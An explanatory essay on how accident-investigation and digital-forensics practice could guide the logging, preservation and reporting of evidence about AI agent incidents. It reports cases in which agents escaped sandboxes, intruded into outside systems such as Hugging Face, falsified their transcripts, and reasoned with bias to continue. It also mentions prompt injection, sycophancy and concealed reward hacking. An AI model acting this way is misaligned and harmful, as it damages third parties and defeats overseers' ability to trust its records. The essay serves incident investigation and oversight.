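# Accident investigation and digital forensics as models for handling evidence of AI incidents

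## What investigators need from evidence and what an AI agent leaves behind

Accident investigators try to find out why something failed, usually an aircraft, a train or a ship, so that it does not fail the same way again. Digital forensic examiners recover and examine data from computers so that their results hold up if disputed, often in court. People in both fields have spent decades settling how to record, store, test and publish evidence.

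AI companies now face the same kind of work. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can act (run commands, browse the web, send messages) as well as write. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of outside organisations, and the companies had to explain why. An agent may do harm because it pursues something its developer did not want, because it makes a mistake, because somebody told it to, or because the ordinary software around the model has a fault. These causes need different repairs. Retraining a model, for example, does not fix a badly set network rule. The companies therefore need to know which evidence would distinguish these causes, and whether the people who investigate crashes and computer crime already know how to collect it.

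### What the two traditions want

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that underpins international civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating air accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of these safety investigations is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. States must assign them to an authority independent of their aviation regulators, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the international associations of airlines (IATA) and pilots (IFALPA).

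The investigative practice that matters most for AI is keeping the facts, analysis and conclusions in separate parts of the final report, as ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) does. In the factual part, investigators describe what happened, starting with the earliest significant events. They include conflicting evidence but may not interpret any of the facts there. The analysis may not introduce new facts. In it, investigators form hypotheses, test them against the record, give reasons for each one they reject, and label any that rest on opinion as opinion. The conclusions keep any doubt that remains after the analysis, so an event described as "likely" in the analysis is still "likely" in the findings. Investigators also list what they ruled out, such as crew fatigue, and what they could not settle, such as which of two pilots was flying.

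ICAO defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to an accident, and contributing factors as those whose absence would have made it less likely or less severe. Neither term implies fault. In *Conclusions in Final Reports* (2008), ICAO's secretariat considered replacing "causes" with "contributing factors". Some states objected that if the official investigators named no cause, other interested parties would name their own and might get it wrong. States may now use either term or both.

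*Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, defines forensic science as the application of science to the law. Its forensic process has four phases. In collection, analysts identify, label and acquire data without damaging their integrity. In examination, they extract the items that look relevant, and in analysis they use legally justifiable methods to answer the question that started the inquiry. In reporting, they present the results and may also explain how they got them, including why they chose their tools. Before analysts collect anything, somebody has to decide whether the evidence may be used in legal or disciplinary proceedings. If so, the analysts keep a chain of custody, a documented history of who held each item, when, and what they did with it. If nobody can tell, they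 preserve the evidence by default.

Suppose an airliner makes an emergency landing with smoke in the cabin, and an engineer finds a scorched electrical connector behind a panel. Two hundred other aircraft carry the same part. A safety investigator wants to cut the connector open that afternoon, because the other aircraft fly that evening, and wants the mechanic who last touched it to talk freely, including about the step he skipped. An examiner preparing for a trial wants the connector kept whole in a sealed bag until experts for both sides can watch the test, because it can only be cut open once. The mechanic's lawyer wants him to say nothing. The two inquiries also need different degrees of certainty. A safety investigator can recommend inspecting all two hundred aircraft on a finding of "probably a contributing factor," but a court can't convict the mechanic on it.

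The gap is narrower in practice than the example suggests. Kent and colleagues wrote for people fixing broken systems as well as those building cases, and Annex 13 requires states to keep wreckage in safe custody. Preservation can also serve safety directly. When OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had taken over machines in its own research network, responders wiped and rebuilt the compromised machines, which removes any evidence not copied first. They also preserved files from an outside account the agents had been using. OpenAI says those files contained login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which helped responders connect the incident to a break-in Hugging Face had already announced.

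### The parts of an agent and the trace each leaves

An agent's run leaves behind mostly text and data. This evidence is scattered because an agent consists of several connected parts, which different organisations may own.

| Part | What it is | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that define the trained model, normally fixed while the agent works | No record of the run, but a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) lets investigators run the same model again |
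| System prompt | Standing instructions from the developer that precede every task | The exact wording in force at the time, and the history of changes to it |
| Scaffold | The ordinary software that builds the model's inputs and carries out its tool calls, the single actions that the agent requests | Source code, change logs and a log of what each component received and sent |
| Tools | A browser, a command line, a database, an email account | The results that came back to the agent, and the tool's own logs, often on somebody else's server |
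| Sandbox | A computing environment meant to isolate the agent from other systems | Configuration files, permissions and network logs |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning text that the model writes before it acts or answers | The text itself, if the developer kept it |

The transcript brings much of this together in an ordered record of one run, with its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results, so it is the natural place to start. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which records help investigate which kinds of cause. It distinguishes system factors (training, the system prompt, the scaffold), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent met) and cognitive errors (failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly). In this scheme, users' prompts and outside material such as web pages help investigate contextual factors,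 and scaffold logs help investigate system factors. Among the activity logs, only the model's reasoning, its outputs and actions, and the accompanying timestamps and identifiers help investigate all three.

A transcript can still leave out the cause. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffold did not give it all the error messages. Someone reading only the model's replies would conclude that it was bad at programming. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in the system prompt, which would not have been visible in the users' chats.

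Causes in training are even harder to identify. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered its users. The company's best guess was that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial by itself. Investigators of such a cause would want a log of what changed between model versions, but even OpenAI, which had its own records, had only a hypothesis.

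Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's chain of thought does not always match the reasoning that produces its actions. Investigators may be tempted to trust it more than any other record because it reads like testimony. The weights partly make up for this problem because they let investigators rerun the model. A crash investigator cannot put a pilot back in the same situation and state of mind, but an AI investigator with the checkpoint, the original inputs and the settings of the run can do something close to that, as long as the software and tools around the model also match.

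### Four explanations for a deleted database

Suppose an online shop asks its agent to delete old records from a practice copy of its customer database. The next morning, the practice copy is unchanged and the real database is empty.

A product bug, meaning a fault in the scaffold, the tools or the sandbox, is the easiest explanation to check. The investigator compares the transcript with the database server's own log, and a single mismatched line comes close to settling the matter. If the model requested a deletion in the practice copy and the scaffold sent the command to the live one, the model did what the shop wanted and the software around it failed.

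In cases of misuse, where a person used the agent to do harm, the trace is in the inputs. It might be a message from an employee with a grudge telling the agent to wipe the live database, together with login records that tie the message to an account. The culprit may also be a stranger who put an instruction in an email or web page that the agent later read (prompt injection). Investigators who find the instruction still need to learn why the agent followed it. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden text in an email extract private data from the assistant. They could not tell from the public record whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hostile text from a trusted request or had identified it and complied anyway.

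A capability error is a failure at the intended task. Perhaps the two databases have names that differ by one character, and the agent picked the wrong one. Its chain of thought refers to the practice copy throughout. It then checks its work against the wrong database and reports success. That pattern suggests a mix-up, and the case would be stronger if the deletions stopped when the run was repeated with clearer names.

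Misalignment is behaviour, malicious or not, that pursues something other than what the developer or user intended. The evidence for it here would be a tool result that identified the database as live, followed by reasoning that acknowledged this, and then the deletion. The agent might have emptied the bigger database because that was the quickest way to free the storage space the shop had asked for. The case would be stronger if the agent also gave the owner a false report, or if it deleted the data in a rerun despite a plain warning.

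Capability error and misalignment are hard to tell apart. Ezell and colleagues put both under cognitive errors, a category that covers doing a task badly and doing a task nobody wanted. That is sensible for someone collecting possible repairs, but it doesn't help determine what the model was aiming to do. A model might write "this is only the practice copy" because it misread a name or because that conclusion allows it to finish the job, and the sentence in the transcript would be the same either way.

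### The two test cases

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. The agents running on these models should have had no internet access, but they gained it on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories; the company reported no effect on its own customers' data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research then studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,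 reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was published on 26 August and puts the number of agents in the attack at about 700.

The Anthropic case consists of four incidents, the first in January 2026 and the others from April onwards. All took place in cybersecurity evaluations built by an outside partner, Irregular. The prompts stated that Claude, Anthropic's model, had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Four versions of Claude gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems: an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6, then Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's production data, and code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic found three of the incidents on 24 July, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, and announced them six days later in *Investigating three real-world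 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It disclosed the January incident on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

Neither case fits a single explanation. Some of the OpenAI agents had tasks that an oversight in the test made impossible, and the sandbox failed to contain the agents, both of which are faults in their surroundings. But METR also found that some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. The agents had also researched ways to falsify their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all small in scale. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a transcript is true just because a computer produced it. The database server's log in the invented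 example is useful because it provides a second record of the same action, and it helps most when the agent could not alter it.

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had taken the real internet for part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought the models had been reckless about harm and had reasoned with bias, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Part of the new evidence came from resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often with the evidence edited, to see how often its behaviour changes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's actions hardly changed when researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and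 that it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic's July post says, in its account of what happened, that Claude "believed" it was in a simulation. Under ICAO's rule, that part of an air-accident report would have included only what Claude wrote and did. Anthropic explained that it had wanted to disclose quickly, which is a fair reason for publishing a partial account. According to IATA and IFALPA, after an accident that draws heightened public attention, the authority should publish a preliminary report within thirty days, with the established facts and the progress of the inquiry. Anthropic could likewise have published the facts first and left the explanation for a later report.

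To Anthropic's credit, the July post included facts that counted against its own verdict. Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four of its runs that the target was a real system, but it never stopped for that reason. Readers therefore had grounds to doubt the verdict before September. Anthropic still thinks that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. In ICAO's terms, the misconfiguration and the misalignment can both be contributing factors, so finding one is no reason to stop looking for the other.

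## Flight recorders and their equivalent for AI agents

Investigators can only test an explanation against what someone chose to record before the incident. Aviation regulators have been revising their recording requirements since the 1960s, often because investigators lacked the data they needed.

### What an airliner records

Large commercial aircraft carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and engine power. The cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's speech and other cockpit sounds. Both recorders, commonly called black boxes, are orange, which makes them easier to find at a crash site.

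The current US rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, lists 91 parameters. Airliners built after 19 August 2002 must record the first 88, and Boeing 737s must also record the other three, which cover the systems that move the rudder. Many aircraft record far more than the minimum. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2020), a new Boeing 737-800 records over 1,500 parameters and an Airbus A380 more than 2,800.

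The list is useful because it covers both commands and results. For the rudder, the recorder stores how far and how hard the pilot pushed the pedal, and the rudder's position. If the pedal moved and the rudder didn't, the investigator looks for a fault in the machinery between them. If the recorder stored only the rudder's position, a pilot's mistake and a mechanical failure could look identical. The recorder also stores whether the autopilot was engaged, because the autopilot can fly the aircraft too.

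Flight recorders sample different parameters at different rates. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airplane Flight Recorder Specifications* (2012), they sample vertical acceleration eight times a second, airspeed once a second, and the altimeter's pressure setting once every 64 seconds. Aircraft built since December 2010 must also sample the pilots' controls eight times a second and, unlike older aircraft, may not alternate between the two pilots' controls to reach the required rate. Investigators must be able to align all the data to within one second.

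The voice recorder has four channels: one for each pilot's microphone, one for other crew, and one for a microphone that picks up the cockpit as a whole. This last microphone also records background noises, including clicks and pops. Investigators can often use these to work out engine speed, system failures and the timing of events, according to *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents.

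### Protecting the recording

Recorders have to survive what the aircraft does not. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada lists the tests in ED-112A, an international standard from the European body EUROCAE:

- an impact shock of 3,400 g
- a crushing load of 5,000 pounds
- a fire of 1,100°C for one hour, and one of 260°C for ten hours
- the pressure at 20,000 feet under the sea for 30 days

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Black box flight recorders* compares the impact test for recorders to hitting something at 270 knots and stopping within 45 centimetres. A beacon on the recorder transmits for 90 days under water. EUROCAE's *ED-112B Change1* (2025) has since revised the deep-sea and immersion tests.

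Much of the protection comes from how manufacturers install the recorders. Under design rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the recorders usually sit in separate containers as far back in the aircraft as practicable, and no single electrical failure outside them may disable both. The voice recorder has about ten minutes of its own power in case the aircraft's supply fails. Within ten minutes of a crash, an automatic mechanism must stop the recorder and block its erase function.

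The crew has little control over what gets recorded. The flight data recorder must run continuously from the start of the takeoff roll to the end of the landing roll. On most modern airliners under British rules, the voice recorder starts automatically before the aircraft moves under its own power. Pilots can switch the voice recorder off, and sometimes should after landing to keep the recording from being overwritten, but switching it off too early can leave evidence unrecorded. The NTSB has urged US regulators to protect recorders against deliberate or accidental deactivation.

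An agent with a command line may be able to edit its log as well as stop the recording, which would give it more control over its record than a pilot has. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified passages in their transcripts. The software that writes an agent's log should therefore run somewhere the agent cannot access.

### From two hours to twenty-five

A cockpit voice recorder runs in a loop, recording over its oldest audio. A crash usually cuts the power, which preserves the final two hours, but after a near miss the aircraft keeps flying and the recorder overwrites the evidence.

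In July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway beside it. It descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft on the taxiway before starting to climb. By the time Air Canada officials learned how serious the event was, the cockpit voice recording was gone. The NTSB still identified several safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of how the crew made decisions, coordinated or perceived their surroundings. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the incident in *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026).

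In October 2018 the NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders for new aircraft. The report behind that recommendation described events in which recordings were overwritten. The FAA counts 14 such events in the report, while the Flight Safety Foundation counts 17. By January 2024 the NTSB had investigated at least 14 more.

The first mandatory voice recorders, in 1966, held 30 minutes. By the time of the FAA's 2026 rule, memory was no longer much of an obstacle to longer recordings, and the agency found that a 25-hour unit cost at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. The FAA estimated that new recorders for the current fleet would cost about $582 million, at $25,000 each, compared with $151 million in extra costs for aircraft built over the next 20 years. Its rule left out existing aircraft, but Congress had already required airlines to replace their recorders by 2030.

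The US dates below come from the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice to operators issued in August 2026. The European Union originally chose 1 January 2021, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/2036* (2020) postponed that date because of the pandemic. The later date appears in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CAT.IDE.A.185 Cockpit voice recorder*, the version of the European rule that Britain kept.

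| Rule | Aircraft | When the 25-hour requirement applies |
|---|---|---|
| US | New airliners | Built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| US | Other new aircraft of about 27,000 kg or more, with 29 or fewer seats | Built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| US | Other new aircraft below that weight | Built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| US | Existing airliners | By 16 May 2030 |
| European rule, as kept by Britain | Aeroplanes over 27,000 kg | First certified on or after 1 January 2022 |

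The two rows for other new US aircraft cover only types that already had to carry a voice recorder. The US started later than Britain, but its requirements will go further because Britain lets older aircraft keep two-hour recorders.

AI companies may need to keep records for much longer than 25 hours. OpenAI took 12 days to connect its agents' escape onto the internet with the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's review of 24 July found incidents going back to April. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. If a 30-day limit had applied to the evaluation logs, the April evidence would have disappeared before anyone looked for it.

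### Recorders in cars and robots

A car's event data recorder is a much smaller device that saves readings such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. In December 2024, the US road safety regulator NHTSA adopted a rule extending the required pre-crash record from five seconds to twenty. These recorders are also less well protected than those in aircraft. *Survivability of Event Data Recorder Data in Exposure to High Temperature* (2015) notes that the data only had to survive standard crash tests, although cars can also catch fire or sink in water.

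UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can keep their lane without the driver steering, requires a separate data store that logs when the automated driving system switches on or off, when it signals the driver to take over, and when the driver overrides it. Investigators can use these entries to establish whether the person or the software was driving, but not why the software drove badly.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots continuously record sensor data and relevant information about their internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. Their proposal is the closest precedent for an AI agent's log. It works best for a robot whose software follows written rules, because the robot can log which rule it applied, while a language model has no such rule to log.

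### What to keep for an agent

Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. For each, they separate what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep for investigators, because complete logs may contain private data or trade secrets.

| Information | In the incident report | Available to investigators |
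|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive extracts | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training methods and data, change logs and, if the incident is serious enough, access to the scaffold's code and the model |
| Information about tools | Each tool's version, what it can do and what access it needs | What the agent tried to do with it, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

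"Every component" includes any other models in the system. A developer may use a second model to check the first one's answers. If a harmful answer gets through, the investigator needs to know what the checker received and what it returned.

Tool records can reveal causes outside the model. In another example from Ezell and colleagues, a customer support agent gives a shopper generic advice because the order system has received too many requests and blocks lookups of past orders. The tool's error log would show the failed lookup.

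Even complete activity logs leave out some context. If an agent works through a browser, screenshots of the session may not show that the user accepted a data-sharing policy the week before. Public instructions for a tool may also change after the incident, so Ezell and colleagues suggest linking to archived copies from the time.

They would have companies keep full logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation needs more time. Companies could keep logs longer from the start when an agent does risky work, such as helping with financial decisions or making purchases through somebody's account. This seems better than a single period for all agents, since a company often learns about an incident late but usually knows in advance which agents can spend money. The law will also set some of these periods.

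Investigation is harder when a customer has a zero-retention agreement, under which the AI company normally stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse. But careful customers can have accidents too, and a powerful agent running without logs is like an aircraft without a flight recorder. The customer could keep the logs itself, which would protect its privacy and still preserve evidence for investigators.

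### One tool call, field by field

The log entry below, with invented values, shows how these recommendations might look for the shop whose agent was meant to delete old records from a practice database.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run, step and agent | Run 0417, step 212, maintenance agent |
| Model and settings | Checkpoint identifier, temperature (how random the model's choices are), random seed |
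| Scaffold and system prompt | Version number of each |
| Times (UTC) | Requested 02:14:07.12, sent 02:14:07.16, returned 02:14:09.87 |
| Tool | Database client, version 5.2 |
| Request as the model wrote it | Delete orders from before 2020 in the practice copy |
| Command as the scaffold sent it | Delete orders |
| Destination | Live database |
| Account and permissions | Maintenance account, with permission to delete in both databases |
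| Checks before sending | Automatic filter: allowed. Human approval: none |
| Result as the tool returned it | 48,210 orders deleted from the live database |
| Result as the model received it | 48,210 orders deleted |
| State before and after | Live database: 48,210 orders, then 0. Practice copy: no change |
| Errors | None |

The scaffold dropped the details of the model's request, so the database client used its defaults, which were the live database and no date limit. The scaffold then removed the database's name from the reply, so the model was unlikely to detect the error. An investigator with only the model's side of the exchange would see a sensible request followed by a success message.

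The separate rows for the request and the command serve the same purpose as the separate readings for the pedal and the rudder. If the model's request had specified the live database, the investigator would examine the model's reasoning and instructions. The permissions row shows a contributing factor either way, because an account for cleaning up a practice copy did not need permission to delete anything in the live database. The log should identify the account but omit its password, because including it would make the log a security risk.

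### What to store and what to recompute

A log like this takes little space. Language models process text in tokens, which in English average about four characters. At one byte per character, the log of a long run of 5 million tokens is about 20 MB.

The model also produces activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes each token. Researchers can study these for signs of what the model represents internally, so an investigator might want them all. Suppose the model has 100 layers, and the scaffold saves 10,000 values from each layer at 2 bytes a value:

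100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 2 MB per token

5,000,000 tokens × 2 MB = 10 TB per run

The activations are 500,000 times the size of the text. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face had produced a run this long, the text would total 14 GB and the activations 7,000 TB.

Saving the weights takes far less storage. A common rule of thumb for the number of weights in a standard language model is 12 times the number of layers times the square of the number of values per layer. Here that gives 120 billion weights, or 240 GB at 2 bytes each. This is about a fortieth of the space needed for the activations from one run, and a single copy serves every run of the same model.

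With the weights and the exact inputs, an investigator can recompute the activations for any passage of interest. The investigator feeds in the text that the model originally read and wrote, without letting it write anything new, so the randomness in its choice of words doesn't matter. Differences in chips or software can still change the activations slightly.

The record has to contain the exact inputs the model received. In a long run, the scaffold may drop or summarise older text to stay within the model's input limit, so a warning near the start of the transcript may no longer have been in the model's input when it acted. The simplest remedy is to save the whole input at every step. For a run with 1,000 steps and an average input of 200,000 tokens, this would take about 800 MB, which is 40 times the size of the transcript but still cheap to store.

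### Cockpit speech and the chain of thought

Investigators value cockpit speech and chains of thought because both are produced during the event, before anyone asks for an explanation. The Air Canada pilots survived, but without the recording the NTSB could not hear what they said to each other on the approach.

In one respect, a model's chain of thought is more closely tied to its actions than a pilot's speech is, since a pilot can pull a lever without saying anything about it. A model that reasons in writing produces each new token partly from the text it has already written, so its reasoning is one of the inputs to what it does next. The reasoning may still be incomplete or misleading, and experiments have to determine how far investigators can trust it.

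Cockpit speech is recorded along with other sounds, so if a pilot says an engine is running normally, investigators can check by listening to the engine. A chain of thought contains only what the model wrote, so investigators have to check it against the tool logs. When several agents work together, as they did at OpenAI, their messages to each other resemble cockpit speech more closely than a chain of thought does, because another agent has to understand them well enough to act.

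Somebody also has to decide what the recording contains. For cockpit audio, the NTSB usually forms a committee with members from the FAA, the airline, the aircraft and engine manufacturers and the pilots' union, who listen together and produce one transcript. A chain of thought is already text, but when a company quotes a few lines from hundreds of runs, outsiders cannot check the selection. A similar committee could at least agree on which passages matter.

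Recording can also change what people say. When the FAA proposed 25-hour recorders, the Teamsters union and several individuals warned that pilots might censor themselves for fear that employers would misread their conversations. The FAA replied that its rules forbid it from using the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, though it has no control over what airlines do with them. AI developers face a similar problem in training. Baker and colleagues (2025), whose work Ezell and colleagues discuss, found that penalising a model for reasoning about reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) can lead it to hide the behaviour. Developers who want to read a model's honest reasoning after an incident therefore have good reason not to penalise that reasoning during training.

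A pilot's gesture makes no sound and may not move any control that the flight data recorder monitors, so both the voice recorder and the data recorder can miss it. The NTSB argued in *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* that cockpit video would have helped explain what crews did in crashes in Texas, Indonesia and Ethiopia, but the FAA had declined to require it, citing privacy, security and cost. A model can likewise compute something that influences its action without writing it down. Researchers may find clues by recomputing the model's activations, but they still have to interpret them.

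An agent's log can also omit some of the agent's own effects. When OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, their transcripts could contain the commands they sent and the replies they received. Anything the code did that wasn't included in those replies would appear only in Hugging Face's records, if anywhere.

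## Legal duties to keep logs and report incidents

After an aircraft accident in the United States, Part 830 of the federal transport regulations requires the operator to notify the NTSB immediately. The operator must also preserve the wreckage, cargo and all records, including those from the flight recorders, until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. Until then, people may move the wreckage only to free the injured, protect the wreckage from further damage or protect the public, and they should first photograph or sketch its position if possible. The operator has ten days to file a written report, so it cannot delay the initial notification until it has an explanation.

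The duty to notify also covers some events in which nobody gets hurt, such as a fire in flight, a flight control failure, a pilot too ill to work, or an airliner landing on a taxiway. An airline can tell whether one of these has happened without judging how dangerous it was. But the list has gaps, such as when an airliner descends towards a taxiway and climbs away without landing, as the Air Canada flight did at San Francisco.

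### High-risk systems in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed logging rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. The article specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. That log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result.

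Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. With an agent, the provider might have the model's inputs and outputs while the deployer has the tools' logs. Neither has to collect the other's records, so an investigator may need to get them from both. Six months is much better than 30 days but may still be too short. For example, Anthropic didn't disclose its January incident until September.

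Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner if the provider establishes a likely link to its system. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must also investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

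This is the closest thing in AI law to the rule against moving wreckage, but it is weaker. The provider only has to inform the authorities before changing the system, so it could do both on the same day. The wording also refers to investigations that alter the system, which leaves it unclear whether an emergency repair counts. A company whose agent is deleting customers' files should not wait to fix it, but it could follow the aviation rule and copy what it is about to change.

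None of this was available to investigators in 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August of that year, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it is delayed too. Even after those dates, a model undergoing a hacking test is unlikely to count as high-risk.

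### General-purpose models in the EU

Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, uses the Hugging Face breach to test how far this duty extends.

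The first difficulty is that the Hugging Face breach may not meet the definition of a serious incident. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property might fit the breach, but "property" appears to mean physical objects. Lawmakers wrote the definition for complete AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models after ChatGPT's release.

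The Commission's guidelines fill the gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches. Their examples include a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI has signed, also covers such breaches. Neither document binds the courts, but LawAI finds the broader reading persuasive because regulators are supposed to learn from incident reports about dangers they cannot see for themselves.

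The second difficulty is that the Act mainly applies to models on the EU market. OpenAI's unreleased internal model was chiefly responsible for the breach, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, two days before the agents began compromising Hugging Face. LawAI concludes that Sol's involvement brings the incident under the Act, and that a report would have to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, it would have been much less clear that OpenAI had a duty to report the incident.

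The Code is more demanding than the Act for companies that sign it. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. They also agree to analyse the root cause, including the inputs that led to the model's behaviour and any safeguards that failed, and to keep their documentation for at least five years. These are the right things to analyse when deciding whether an incident came from the model's aims or from a fault in the system around it. However, a company could keep all its documentation about an incident and still delete the model checkpoint it would need to test its explanation.

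OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, in which case a company's lawyers can decide whether the regulator learns of an attack.

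### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition of a "critical safety incident" but have shorter deadlines. The comparison below draws on Fischer and Presta, on the law firm Akerman's analysis of the Illinois bill, and, for New York's reporting office, on *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026).

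| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after loss of control; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; or deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Essentially the same | The same four categories |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
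| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | DIGIT, an office created by the act | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Incident evidence to keep | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Incident investigation required | None | None | None |

Fischer and Presta say the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the beginning of 2027. Akerman, writing before Illinois's governor signed the bill, gave January 2028 as the start date for the bill's core requirements. From 2028 Illinois will also require annual independent audits. These check whether a developer complies with the law and its own safety framework, and they are no substitute for investigating an incident soon after it happens.

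LaRoche (2026) discusses the last two rows of the table in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* and argues that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could file its report on time, let the logs expire on their usual schedule a few weeks later, and still comply with all three reporting laws.

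The incident report would not make up for the missing logs. According to LawAI, California requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. Updates are optional. For the online shop whose agent emptied the wrong database, "an AI agent deleted customer records" would be short, plain and accurate whether the cause was the model, the scaffold or a resentful employee, so it would not help investigators tell which.

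### Hugging Face and the California threshold

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara. This fits the wording of SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, and no public account of the breach describes harm close to the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

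Deception is the only category that might have applied, because some of the agents falsified parts of their transcripts. California excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, so that exception may not have applied. The developer would still have to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI argues that no developer can judge this confidently. An airline, by contrast, does not have to estimate the probability of a future disaster before it reports a fire.

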